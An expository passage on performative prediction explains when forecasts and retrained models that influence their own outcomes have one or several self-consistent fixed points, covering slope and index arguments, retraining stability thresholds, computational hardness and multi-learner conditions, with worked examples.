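In the market experiments where everyone forecast the current price, L was just below 1 whether prices moved with the forecasts or against them, so only one forecast could be accurate. When L exceeds 1, an outcome that always moves against its forecast still has exactly one accurate forecast, however strongly people react, but an outcome that moves with its forecast can have several. Strong influence does not guarantee that it will.

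### Counting the crossings

The difference f(p) − p is the amount by which the true probability exceeds the announced one. Suppose f has no jumps, 0 and 1 are not accurate forecasts, and the slope of f is never exactly 1 where its graph meets the diagonal. The difference is then positive at 0 and negative at 1, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

The difference between the graph of f and the diagonal changes sign at every accurate forecast. From left to right, it goes from positive to negative where the slope of f is below 1, because the diagonal rises faster than the graph, and from negative to positive where the slope is above 1. These changes must alternate, and the first and last must both be from positive to negative. So there is always one more crossing with a slope below 1 than with a slope above 1, which makes the total odd. If the slope is below 1 at every crossing,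 there is only one crossing.

The count can be even if 0 or 1 is accurate. Suppose the chance of a spontaneous protest is f(p) = 2p(1 − p), because nobody turns up if nobody expects a protest, and the police close the square if they are sure of one. The only accurate forecasts are 0 and 0.5. A response that jumps can also break the rule, as with the student whose school helps anyone with a forecast below 0.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that such jumps are common when decision-makers act on a cutoff.

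A condition on the whole graph is more useful, because a forecaster usually wants to know how many crossings there are before finding them. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, exactly one forecast is accurate, because the graph never rises steeply enough to meet the diagonal twice. Unlike the requirement that L be below 1, this condition doesn't limit how steeply the graph may fall. A traffic forecast meets it if the forecast's only effect is to drive people away from the predicted jam.

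Revision can still miss the accurate forecast, as it did in the earlier example with a slope of −10, where only 4/11 was accurate. Smaller revisions solve this problem. If the forecaster moves only a tenth of the way towards each outcome, a first forecast of 0.35 leads to 0.365, then 0.3635, then 0.36365, which is very close to 4/11.

Moving a forecast a share t of the way toward the outcome it would produce multiplies a small distance from an accurate forecast by about 1 − t(1 − s), where s is the slope of the outcome as a function of the forecast, measured at the accurate forecast. If s is below 1, a small enough t always brings the forecast closer to the accurate one. If s is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every positive t, so even small revisions move the forecast further away.

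### The bank and the startup

The bank's response map was f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and its slope is

1 − 1.5(3p² − 3.2p + 0.69)

This is above 1 only between 0.3 and about 0.77, and it peaks at 1.245 near 0.53. L is therefore 1.245, far less than the L of 10 for the map with one accurate forecast.

Heitzig gives a similar formula for the founder who asks about her startup's chance of success:

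f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

| | Lowest accurate forecast | Middle | Highest | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.1 (slope 0.4) | 0.6 (slope 1.225) | 0.9 (slope 0.64) | 1.245, near 0.53 |
| Startup | 0.1 (slope 0.49) | 0.8 (slope 1.17) | 0.9 (slope 0.79) | 1.33, near 0.66 |

In both examples, only the middle forecast has a slope above 1, so it separates the starting points that lead to the lowest forecast from those that lead to the highest. For the startup, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.31, then 0.23, and further revisions approach 0.1. To reach 0.9 by revision, the forecaster would have to start above 0.8.

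These examples have three accurate forecasts because of both the steepness and the position of their graphs. Suppose the bank becomes slightly safer, so the probability of a run falls by the same amount at every forecast. The slopes don't change, but the two upper crossings of the diagonal move towards each other. When the fall reaches about 2.2 percentage points, they meet at 0.77, where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it. If the fall is three percentage points, the only accurate forecast is about 0.056, although the steepest slope is still 1.245.

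The startup's three accurate forecasts are even more fragile. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the true chance of success exceeds the announced one by less than half a percentage point. Lowering the whole graph by half a point would remove both upper crossings and leave only one accurate forecast, near 0.09. A forecaster is unlikely to know investors' reactions precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Heitzig built the example to show how a set-valued answer works, and it does that well, but it isn't evidence that a slope a little above 1 usually produces several accurate forecasts.

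### Searching for every accurate forecast

A forecaster who has a model of people's reactions can calculate f(p) without publishing p, and so can find an accurate forecast by repeatedly halving the search range. For the bank, f(0.5) is 0.476, which is below 0.5, so the graph must cross the diagonal between 0 and 0.5. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within 0.001. This method works for any L, but it finds only one accurate forecast, and here it would miss those at 0.6 and 0.9.

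To find all of them, the forecaster can divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width h and calculate f at the midpoint m of each cell. If a cell contains an accurate forecast p*, then p* is at most h/2 from m. Moving from p* to m changes the forecast by at most h/2 and the outcome by at most Lh/2, and the two were equal at p*, so

|m − f(m)| ≤ (1 + L)h/2

The forecaster can rule out every cell where the gap at the midpoint is larger than this.

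For the bank, cells of width 0.1 are too wide for the search to rule any out. With a width of 0.01, the limit is about 0.0112, and the search rules out 78 of the 100 cells. The other 22 form three stretches, from 0.08 to 0.12, from 0.55 to 0.66 and from 0.86 to 0.93. The middle stretch is the longest because the graph stays closest to the diagonal there.

A surviving cell may not contain an accurate forecast, but each stretch contains at least one, because f(p) − p has opposite signs at its two ends. The slope of f is below 1 throughout the first and third stretches and above 1 throughout the second, so f(p) − p only falls or only rises within each stretch and equals zero just once. The bank therefore has exactly three accurate forecasts, and the forecaster could have established this without knowing the factorised formula.

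*The number of relative equilibria in the PCR4PB* (2022) uses the same approach to count equilibrium positions in a problem from celestial mechanics. It discards regions that can't contain a solution, keeps halving the rest, and then applies a test that can prove a region contains exactly one. Halving only the surviving regions takes much less work than using a fine grid everywhere.

The search depends on a reliable upper limit on L and accurate values of f. If each value may be wrong by up to e, the forecaster must add e to the limit before ruling out a cell. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the bank's true probability exceeds the announced one by at most 2.2 percentage points, so with errors of three points the forecaster could not tell whether the graph crosses the diagonal there.

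A graph that touches the diagonal without crossing it causes a different problem, because the forecaster can never tell whether it touches the diagonal or only comes very close. The forecaster can't rule out the cell around that point, however narrow it becomes, and can't confirm that it contains an accurate forecast, since f(p) − p has the same sign on both sides. Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015), in *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe a similar search for the zeros of a function, which is guaranteed to finish only if the function never touches zero without crossing it.

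### Several forecasts at once

When a forecaster publishes several probabilities together and each can affect every outcome, the slope becomes a matrix, Df. The entry in row i and column j is the change in outcome i per unit change in forecast j. The test is then the sign of the determinant of I − Df, where I is the identity matrix, rather than whether the slope is above or below 1. With a single forecast, this determinant is 1 minus the slope, so it is positive when the slope is below 1 and negative when the slope is above 1.

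The count works as before if no accurate set of forecasts includes a 0 or a 1 and the determinant is nonzero at every accurate set. Each accurate set then has an index of +1 if the determinant is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the indices add up to 1. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) gives two properties of the index that explain why the sum is 1. The index of a region is the sum of the indices of the solutions inside it, and it stays the same as the map changes gradually unless a solution reaches the region's boundary.

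We can therefore gradually replace f with a map that gives the same probabilities whatever the forecasts are, all strictly between 0 and 1. Accurate sets may merge and disappear on the way, but none can reach the boundary, because every mixture of the two maps also gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The final map has one accurate set, with an index of +1, so the indices of f's accurate sets must also add up to 1. If they are all positive, f has only one accurate set.

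Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, applies this to people who make a yes-or-no choice and care what others choose. Each person belongs to one of several types, and each type may want to copy some types and differ from others. In equilibrium, expecting certain shares of people to choose yes leads exactly those shares to do so, which is the same condition as self-consistency. Volpe proves that the number of equilibria is finite and odd for almost all distributions of people's tastes, and that there is exactly one if the spectral radius of Df is below 1 at every equilibrium.

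The spectral radius of Df is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The determinant of I − Df is the product of 1 − λ over all eigenvalues λ of Df. If the spectral radius is below 1, each real eigenvalue contributes a positive factor. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, whose factors also multiply to a positive number. The determinant is therefore positive, and so is the index.

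This condition can hold even when some influences are very strong. If influence runs in only one direction, the spectral radius is zero. For example, a forecast that a supplier's workers will strike may greatly affect whether a factory closes. If the strike forecast doesn't affect the strike, and the closure forecast affects neither event, only one pair of forecasts is accurate. Revision reaches it in two steps, because the first gives the right probability for the strike and the second gives the right one for the closure.

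But the condition is stricter than uniqueness requires. It fails for the single forecast with a slope of −10, where the spectral radius is 10. *Applications of the Poincaré–Hopf Theorem* (2019) proves a similar result for systems that adjust continuously, such as models of epidemics. If every equilibrium is stable under continuous adjustment, there is only one. Continuous adjustment is like revising a forecast in very small steps, so this version covers the slope of −10.

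### When two forecasts each lower the other outcome

A single outcome that moves against its forecast always has one accurate forecast, but this is not always true of two outcomes. Volpe describes two groups deciding whether to take a medical treatment, such as a vaccine, where each group prefers to differ from the other. Suppose a health agency publishes a forecast of uptake for each group, and each group responds only to the forecast for the other. If the forecast for the other group is 30 percent or lower, 90 percent of a group take the treatment. If it is 70 percent or higher, 10 percent do. In between, uptake falls by two percentage points for each point the forecast rises.

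Forecasts of 50 percent for both groups are accurate, and so are forecasts of 90 percent for one group and 10 percent for the other. Starting from 50 percent for both, raising the first group's forecast by one point lowers the second group's uptake by two points. If the agency then lowers the second group's forecast to match, the first group's uptake rises by four points, so the two negative influences together reinforce the original change.

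When neither forecast affects its own outcome, the determinant is 1 minus the product of the two slopes. When both forecasts are 50 percent, the determinant is 1 − (−2)(−2) = −3. At the other two accurate pairs, the responses are flat, so the determinant is 1. The indices are −1, +1 and +1, which add up to the required 1. If each slope were −0.8 instead, the determinant would be 0.36 and the loop would be too weak to produce more than one accurate pair.

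In Volpe's example, both groups would benefit from the treatment, and each prefers the equilibrium in which most of its own members take it. If the agency chooses between the two unequal forecasts, it decides which group mostly gets treated, and raising uptake in one group lowers it in the other.

Biologists studied such loops long before anyone applied them to forecasts. In the late 1940s, Max Delbrück proposed that mutual inhibition could explain how cells come to differ, according to *The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture* (Katz, 2026). René Thomas later conjectured that a system can have several steady states only if it contains a positive circuit, which is a closed loop with an even number of negative influences. Two groups that avoid each other form a positive circuit, but if one group copies the other while the other avoids it, the circuit is negative.

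Soulé (2003) proved the conjecture in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*. In its general form, the rule can fail when quantities have limits, and Soulé gives an example with two steady states at the edge of the allowed range and no positive circuit. Probabilities have limits, but Soulé also proved a version that covers them. Under that version, if a smooth response map has no positive circuit at any set of forecasts, only one set can be accurate.

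With two forecasts, we can see why by writing out the determinant:

(1 − a)(1 − d) − bc

The effects of each forecast on its own outcome are a and d, and the effects on the other outcome are b and c. A forecast that raises its own outcome is a positive circuit by itself, so without positive circuits a and d are at most zero, and so is the product bc. The determinant, (1 − a)(1 − d) − bc, is therefore at least 1 everywhere. This makes the index always positive, so only one pair of forecasts can be accurate, however strong the influences are.

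This test is attractive because it needs only the signs of the influences. Katz points out that in many applications people know which way one quantity affects another but not the exact formula. A forecaster might likewise know that a jam forecast keeps drivers away without knowing how many.

A positive circuit alone doesn't show that several sets of forecasts are accurate. *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) stresses that other conditions must also hold, either in the structure of the network or in the values of its variables and parameters. For example, the forecast of petrol shortages raises its own outcome, but its slope is 0.5, so only one forecast is accurate.

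Volpe gives a partial converse for networks with no negative circuit. In almost all such cases, if revision moves away from one equilibrium, at least two others attract it. The treatment example fits this pattern, with revision moving away from the equilibrium of 50 percent for both groups.

Strong negative effects of each forecast on its own outcome can restore uniqueness. Suppose people in both groups also become less willing to take the treatment when they expect high uptake in their own group. One of Volpe's results implies there is only one equilibrium if the two groups discourage each other equally and each discourages its own members at least as much as it discourages the other group. The groups' effects on each other still form a positive feedback loop, but the effects within each group outweigh it.

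When the signs don't settle the question, the forecaster has to search, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 100 cells for one probability, but 10²⁰ for ten. Anagnostides and colleagues show that any method that works by trying forecasts and observing the responses may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of quantities, even when L is only slightly above 1 and the forecaster wants just one approximately accurate set of forecasts.

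They also show that a complete description of the response map is unlikely to help enough, because finding even one approximately accurate set of forecasts from it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Counting the accurate sets by locating each in turn is at least as hard as finding one. With many linked forecasts, proving that only one set is accurate would therefore usually require using the structure of the influences, such as their signs or a limit on their strength.

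## Measuring influence with many outcomes or a retrained model

The Lipschitz constant L compares a difference between outcomes with a difference between forecasts. For a single probability, there is one obvious way to measure both. But a forecast of who will win an election is a list of probabilities, and the distance between two lists can be measured in several ways. The same response map can have an L below 1 by one measure and above 1 by another.

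The total variation distance between two lists is the amount of probability that must move between outcomes to turn one list into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences. It is also the largest difference between the two lists in the probability of any event, such as "candidate 1 or candidate 3 wins". The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

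### Four candidates and two distances

Suppose a newspaper forecasts a party leadership election. Candidates 1 and 2 are the leading contenders, and candidates 3 and 4 are outsiders with no real chance. If the newspaper predicts a win for candidate 1 or 2, candidate 1 wins with probability 0.9 and candidate 2 with probability 0.1. If it predicts a win for an outsider, worried members rally behind candidate 2 as a compromise, and these probabilities are reversed. If the forecast divides its probability between the two pairs, the result is a mixture in the same proportions:

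f(p) = (p₁ + p₂)(0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) + (p₃ + p₄)(0.1, 0.9, 0, 0)

Compare a forecast that gives candidates 1 and 2 an even chance with one that gives the two outsiders an even chance.

| | Total variation | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the forecasts | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between the results | 0.8 | 1.13 |

No pair of forecasts gives a higher ratio in either column. The party members respond only to the outsiders' total, and any change in it shifts 0.8 times as much probability between candidates 1 and 2. So L is 0.8 in total variation and 0.8√2, or about 1.13, in Euclidean distance. The Euclidean figure is higher because the forecasts differ by 0.5 for each of four candidates, while the results differ by 0.8 for each of two, and squaring gives more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones.

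Only the first test proves that there is a single accurate forecast, which is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The proof works with any distance for which L is below 1, and it still holds if L is above 1 in another distance, because whether a forecast is accurate doesn't depend on how distance is measured.

Total variation is especially convenient when the response is a mixture like this one. Any change in the forecast consists of transfers of probability between candidates, and each transfer changes the result in proportion to its size. L is therefore the largest distance between the results of any two forecasts that each give a single candidate a 100% chance of winning. With four candidates, the newspaper needs to compare only six pairs of forecasts. For such mixtures, L cannot exceed 1 in total variation, and it equals 1 only if two of these forecasts lead to results with no possible winner in common.

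In that case the Euclidean test may succeed where the total variation test fails. Suppose that naming candidate 1 gives candidates 1 and 2 a 50% chance each, naming candidate 2 gives candidates 3 and 4 a 50% chance each, and naming either of the others gives all four a 25% chance each. L is then 1 in total variation but about 0.71 in Euclidean distance, so the only accurate forecast gives each candidate 0.25.

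The choice of distance also determines what the error bound means. In the original example, suppose the newspaper publishes (0.8, 0.15, 0.03, 0.02). The result is (0.86, 0.14, 0, 0), which is a total variation distance of 0.06 from the published forecast. Dividing this distance by 1 − L gives 0.3, so every published probability, for a candidate or any group of candidates, is within 30 percentage points of its value in the accurate forecast. The largest actual difference is 10 points.

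Forecasters can also give some differences more weight than others. In the earlier supplier and factory example, the strike forecast affected the factory's closure, but neither forecast affected the strike. Suppose each one-point rise in the strike forecast can raise the chance of closure by up to three points. If distance is the larger of the differences in strike and closure probability, L is 3. Now suppose we multiply differences in strike probability by four before comparing. A one-point difference in strike forecasts then counts as four and leads to a difference of at most three. This lowers L to 0.75, so this test also shows that only one pair of forecasts is accurate.

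### How a model changes its own training data

A bank that scores loan applications deploys a model rather than a single forecast. The model's parameters, θ, determine every applicant's score, and applicants may change their behaviour in response. The bank then retrains the model on the new data, which changes the data again. The retraining map, G, takes the deployed model's parameters to those that best fit the data produced under that model. A stable point is a model for which G(θ) = θ.

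Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in their 2020 paper with Perdomo and Zrnic, found a condition under which retraining leads to a unique stable point. It uses three constants:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they produce are at most ε apart.
- The joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and its slope is the rate at which it changes as the parameters change. This slope changes by at most β per unit change in a data point, or per unit change in the parameters.
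- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. As a parameter increases by one unit, the slope of the loss must rise by at least γ.

They use Euclidean distance between parameters and the earth mover's distance between data sets. Total variation counts only how much probability moves, but the earth mover's distance multiplies each amount by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the model's weights on them, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk of default. If two models' weights were a distance of 1 apart, each applicant's data under one model differed from their data under the other by at most ε.

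### Why the threshold is γ/β

With a single parameter, the condition follows from the fact that the loss has a slope of zero at its minimum. Let s(θ, φ) be the average slope of the loss at parameter φ on the data that model θ produces. Since G(θ) and G(θ′) are the best fits to their own data,

s(θ, G(θ)) = 0 and s(θ′, G(θ′)) = 0

Now take the model G(θ′) and evaluate it on the other data, those that θ produces. The slope on these data is zero at G(θ) and changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so

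|s(θ, G(θ′))| ≥ γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|

This slope can't be very large, though, because it was zero on the data from θ′, and the two sets of data are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart. Moving the data by that much changes the average slope by at most β times as much:

|s(θ, G(θ′))| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|

Combining the two inequalities gives

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ)|θ − θ′|

The L of the retraining map is therefore at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable point and retraining approaches it, by Banach's theorem. With many parameters, the slope becomes a vector and the argument is the same. If the best allowed model lies at the edge of the allowed range, the slope of the loss there may not be zero, but no small move within the range can lower the loss, which is enough for the same bound.

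The earlier condition on forecasts is a special case. If the model is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, and the best fit is the average outcome. Retraining then means revising the forecast to match the outcome, and the condition is that ε is below 1.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no better general rate is possible under these assumptions. In the worst case, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ.

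Strong convexity is necessary for this guarantee, even when the model has almost no influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's paper gives an example in which the parameter lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times the deployed parameter θ, and the loss is β times the outcome times the new parameter. If the deployed parameter is positive, the outcome is positive, so the loss is smallest at −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the loss is then smallest at 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, although 0 is stable.

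Changing the units of the parameters doesn't help either. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that if rescaling halves ε, it also halves the part of β that concerns the data and divides γ by four, so εβ/γ stays the same. A different kind of distance may still help, as it did with the four candidates. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the retraining condition to any norm, provided that ε, β and γ are all measured consistently with it.

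The condition can also be far too cautious. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' version of the credit simulation, γ/β was about 0.011. Their training still approached a stable model when ε was 100, about 9,000 times that threshold, if it collected more data between deployments. But in the 2020 paper's smaller simulation, which had two features, retraining oscillated when ε was large. If ε is above γ/β, the bank therefore knows only that this proof doesn't apply.

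### At and above the threshold

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend the earlier example, in which the outcome z is 1 + εθ, to a loss of −βzθ + γθ²/2, which is smallest when θ is βz/γ. The retraining map is therefore

G(θ) = (β/γ)(1 + εθ)

Suppose β is 2 and γ is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The table shows what happens when retraining starts from a parameter of 0.

| ε | Retraining map | Stable point | Parameters after each retraining |
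|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 + 0.5θ | 4 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 + θ | none | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 + 1.5θ | −4 | 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 |

Below the threshold, retraining approaches the only stable point. At the threshold, each retraining adds 2, and there is no stable point. Above the threshold, there is again exactly one stable point, −4, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5, so retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

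As with a single forecast whose slope is above 1, smaller adjustments don't solve this problem, because they still move the parameter away from the stable point.

The example also depends on letting the parameter grow without limit. If it must stay between −10 and 10, an ε of 0.5, the threshold, gives one stable point instead of none. That point is 10, the closest allowed value to the best fit of 12. An ε of 0.75 gives three stable points instead of one, because −10 and 10 join −4 as the closest allowed values to their best fits. The 2020 paper proves that a stable point exists if the allowed parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is continuous and convex, and the data respond without jumps.

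### Measuring changes in predictions

The 2020 condition is hard to apply to neural networks because their loss is usually not convex in the parameters, and very different parameters can give identical predictions. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the list of parameters but none of the predictions. If people respond only to the predictions, this change doesn't affect them, so the distance between parameters is the wrong measure.

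In 2023 Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Gauthier Gidel addressed this by measuring distance between predictions. They also required strong convexity only with respect to the predictions, which squared error satisfies whatever the structure of the network. Khorsandi and colleagues simplified their condition and removed a constant that made it stricter. The new condition is

√κ × M/γ < 1

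M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is now its minimum curvature with respect to predictions. The chi-squared divergence between two models' data distributions must be at most the sensitivity κ times the average squared difference between the models' predictions, which is why the condition contains a square root. This divergence is the sum of the squared differences between the distributions' probabilities, each divided by one of the two probabilities. Khorsandi and colleagues also require all the data distributions to give roughly similar weight to differences between predictions.

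This condition can't always replace the older one, because the chi-squared divergence is infinite if one model produces data that are impossible under the other. In the 2020 credit simulation, every applicant shifts by an exact amount, so a tiny change in the model can make the divergence infinite while the earth mover's distance stays small. Khorsandi and colleagues instead simulate a bank whose applicants sometimes have their changeable features redrawn at random, more often if their predicted risk is high. Changing the model then makes some kinds of data more or less common without creating new kinds.

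They also report that, in a special case of their framework, retraining on an equal mixture of the last two data sets guarantees convergence up to a ratio of about 1.155, rather than 1. In their credit simulation, using two data sets instead of one roughly halved the change in loss after each deployment, and adding more data sets brought smaller gains.

This extension seems too broad for outcomes that move in the same direction as the prediction, because averaging works by damping swings from one side of the accurate forecast to the other. If the slope is −1.1, ordinary revision moves away from the accurate forecast, but revising to the average of the last two outcomes shrinks the distance by about a quarter per round in the long run. If the slope is 1.1, the forecast doesn't swing, and the distance still grows by about 6.6 percent per round, compared with 10 percent without averaging. The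 forecast may eventually settle somewhere else, but averaging can't bring it back to the accurate forecast it started near.

### Finding a stable model just above the threshold

Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness result for linked forecasts also applies to retrained models when εβ/γ exceeds 1, even with squared-error loss and data that respond linearly. Finding a model that is stable to within 0.001 by their measure is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when this ratio is no higher than about 1.07.

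The reason is that a weakly expanding response can hide a hard problem. Take any map T whose fixed points are difficult to find, and suppose that deploying θ produces the outcome

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

If λ is small, this outcome is always close to θ, so the sensitivity is barely above 1. Its fixed points are still exactly those of T, so a stable model would solve the original problem. But the developer has to measure stability more precisely as λ shrinks, because the gap between θ and the outcome is only λ times the gap between θ and T(θ).

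The problem remains manageable for ratios slightly above 1. If the developer accepts an error of δ, Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ratios up to roughly 1 + δ⁴. They also cite a 2025 result that reaches roughly 1 + δ, but its running time grows faster as δ shrinks. These results concern the worst case as the number of parameters grows, so a particular model may still settle easily far above the threshold, as the credit simulation shows.

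### Mixtures of models

A developer can avoid both the hardness and the need for a smooth response by randomising between models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that any no-regret algorithm yields such mixtures. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per deployment approaches zero, and the mixture that chooses at random among all the deployed models approaches stability.

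The paper makes no assumption about how the data respond. In its example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and 0 if it is higher. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead starts at 0 and then always publishes the average of all outcomes so far, the next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The outcomes still alternate, so in the long run half of them are 1 and the forecasts approach 0.5. No fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on these outcomes in the long run.

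This approach may require many deployments, which is a problem for a company that can release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly the number of parameters times log(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable error, again without assuming that the response is smooth. Their method still needs a convex loss, and they give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25.

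Farina and Perdomo also show how to turn a mixture back into a single model. If εβ/γ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stronger definition of stability, the model with the mixture's average parameters is stable to within the same error. This holds even when the ratio equals 1, if the allowed parameters are bounded. The number of deployments needed doesn't grow as the ratio approaches 1.

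The stable mixture still need not be unique. With squared error, each of the bank's three accurate forecasts of a run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, is stable on its own, and so is any random choice among them. Randomising ensures that a stable option exists, but it also adds to the number of stable options.

### A stable model can be wrong every day

A stable model is the best a developer can find by retraining on its own data, but it may still be inaccurate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a service that predicts the length of a car journey from the weather. Suppose the journey usually takes 30 minutes when it's sunny and 42 when it rains, and half of all days are rainy. For every minute the prediction exceeds 30, enough drivers avoid the route to shorten the journey by half a minute.

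A model that uses the weather is stable when it predicts 30 minutes for sunny days and 38 for rainy ones. Both predictions are accurate, since predicting 38 cuts the rainy journey from 42 to 38. A model that can't use the weather has to give the same prediction every day, and its only stable prediction is 34 minutes. The journey then takes 28 minutes on sunny days and 40 on rainy days, so the prediction is wrong by six minutes every day. The average journey is still 34 minutes, so retraining returns the same model.

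A stable parameter is a self-consistent forecast only if the loss is smallest when the prediction matches the outcome and the model is flexible enough to match it. In the table above, the stable parameter for an ε of 0.25 is 4 but the outcome is 2, because the loss used there is smallest when the parameter is twice the outcome.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible loss either. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability by retraining one model, but to find the model with the lowest loss, they must compare every model on the data it would itself produce. The 2020 paper gives an example with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 75 percent heads is stable and accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 83 percent raises the true chance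 of heads to only about 77 percent, but lowers the expected squared error to about 0.183 because the coin has become easier to predict.

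## Several predictors acting on the same outcome

Several forecasters often predict the same event, and people react to all of them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing map apps, whose predictions jointly affect which roads fill up. Each app may have little influence even if all of them together have a lot.

Suppose ten newspapers each publish a probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and the true probability is

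f(p₁, …, p₁₀) = 0.12(p₁ + … + p₁₀) − 0.1

or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. If nine newspapers publish 0.5, the true probability is 0.44 + 0.12p, where p is the tenth newspaper's forecast, and only 0.5 is accurate. A researcher who studied the tenth newspaper alone would find an influence of 0.12 and conclude that it has one accurate forecast.

But all ten newspapers are predicting the same event, so they can all be accurate only if they publish the same number, p. The true probability is then 1.2p − 0.1, which has a slope of 1.2, and forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate. The researcher's conclusion holds only if the other nine forecasts stay fixed.

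As in the market experiments, shared errors are harder to notice than individual ones. A newspaper that publishes 0.6 while the others publish 0.5 is off by almost nine points, but if all ten publish 0.6, they are off by only two points.

Saxena and colleagues used language models to simulate a market with the same structure. Each of the six forecasters moved the price by about 0.16 per unit, but together they moved it by about 0.95.

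### A matrix of influences

Mahrous and Di Pietro give a condition for uniqueness that takes account of who influences whom. Their reflexivity matrix, written R here, has one row and one column for each learner, meaning anyone who retrains a model or revises a forecast. The entry in row i and column j is

Rᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/γᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ limits how much the slope of learner i's loss changes per unit change in learner j's model, and γᵢ is the minimum curvature of learner i's loss. Dividing aᵢⱼ by γᵢ limits how far learner i's best model moves, as in the condition for a single learner. The diagonal entries are each learner's effect on itself.

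If the spectral radius of R is below 1, exactly one set of models is stable, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. For the ten newspapers with squared-error loss, every entry of R is 0.12 and the spectral radius is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, so the condition is not met. If each newspaper's influence were 0.09, the spectral radius would be 0.9, so only one common forecast could be accurate.

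The proof compares two sets of models. Let dⱼ be the distance between learner j's models in the two sets. After every learner retrains, the distance between learner i's new models is at most

Rᵢ₁d₁ + Rᵢ₂d₂ + … + Rᵢₖdₖ

where k is the number of learners. No entry of R is negative, so Perron–Frobenius theory, which concerns such matrices, applies. It guarantees that if the spectral radius is below 1, there are positive weights q₁, …, qₖ and a number α below 1 such that, for every learner i,

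Rᵢ₁q₁ + Rᵢ₂q₂ + … + Rᵢₖqₖ ≤ αqᵢ

Now divide each distance dⱼ by its weight qⱼ, and let D be the largest result. Each dⱼ is then at most qⱼD, so the distance between learner i's new models is at most

(Rᵢ₁q₁ + Rᵢ₂q₂ + … + Rᵢₖqₖ)D ≤ αqᵢD

Dividing by qᵢ shows that each learner's weighted distance is now at most αD. Retraining is therefore a contraction in this distance, and the result follows from Banach's theorem.

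For example, suppose a small lender gets many applicants whom a large bank has rejected. Each unit change in the bank's model moves the lender's best model by up to 2 units, while a unit change in the lender's model moves the bank's best model by up to 0.3 units. If neither model affects its own data, the spectral radius is √(2 × 0.3), or about 0.77. Weights of 2.5 for the lender and 1 for the bank satisfy the inequality with α = 0.8, because 2 × 1 = 0.8 × 2.5 and 0.3 × 2.5 is less than 0.8 × 1.

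Without the weights, the distance can grow at first, because a one-unit difference in the bank's model can become a two-unit difference in the lender's. Mahrous and Di Pietro saw this temporary growth in a simulation with 100 learners, even though the spectral radius was 0.5.

The condition ignores the direction of each influence, so it can fail even when there is only one accurate forecast. If ten map apps predict the same jam and each app's forecast lowers the jam's probability by 0.12 per unit increase in the forecast, the spectral radius is again 1.2. But the joint slope is negative (−1.2), so there is still only one accurate forecast.

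### Comparison with a single number

Narang and colleagues had already proved a uniqueness result that summarises all the influences in a single number. In the notation used earlier for a single learner, their condition is

√((ε₁β₁/γ)² + … + (εₖβₖ/γ)²) < 1

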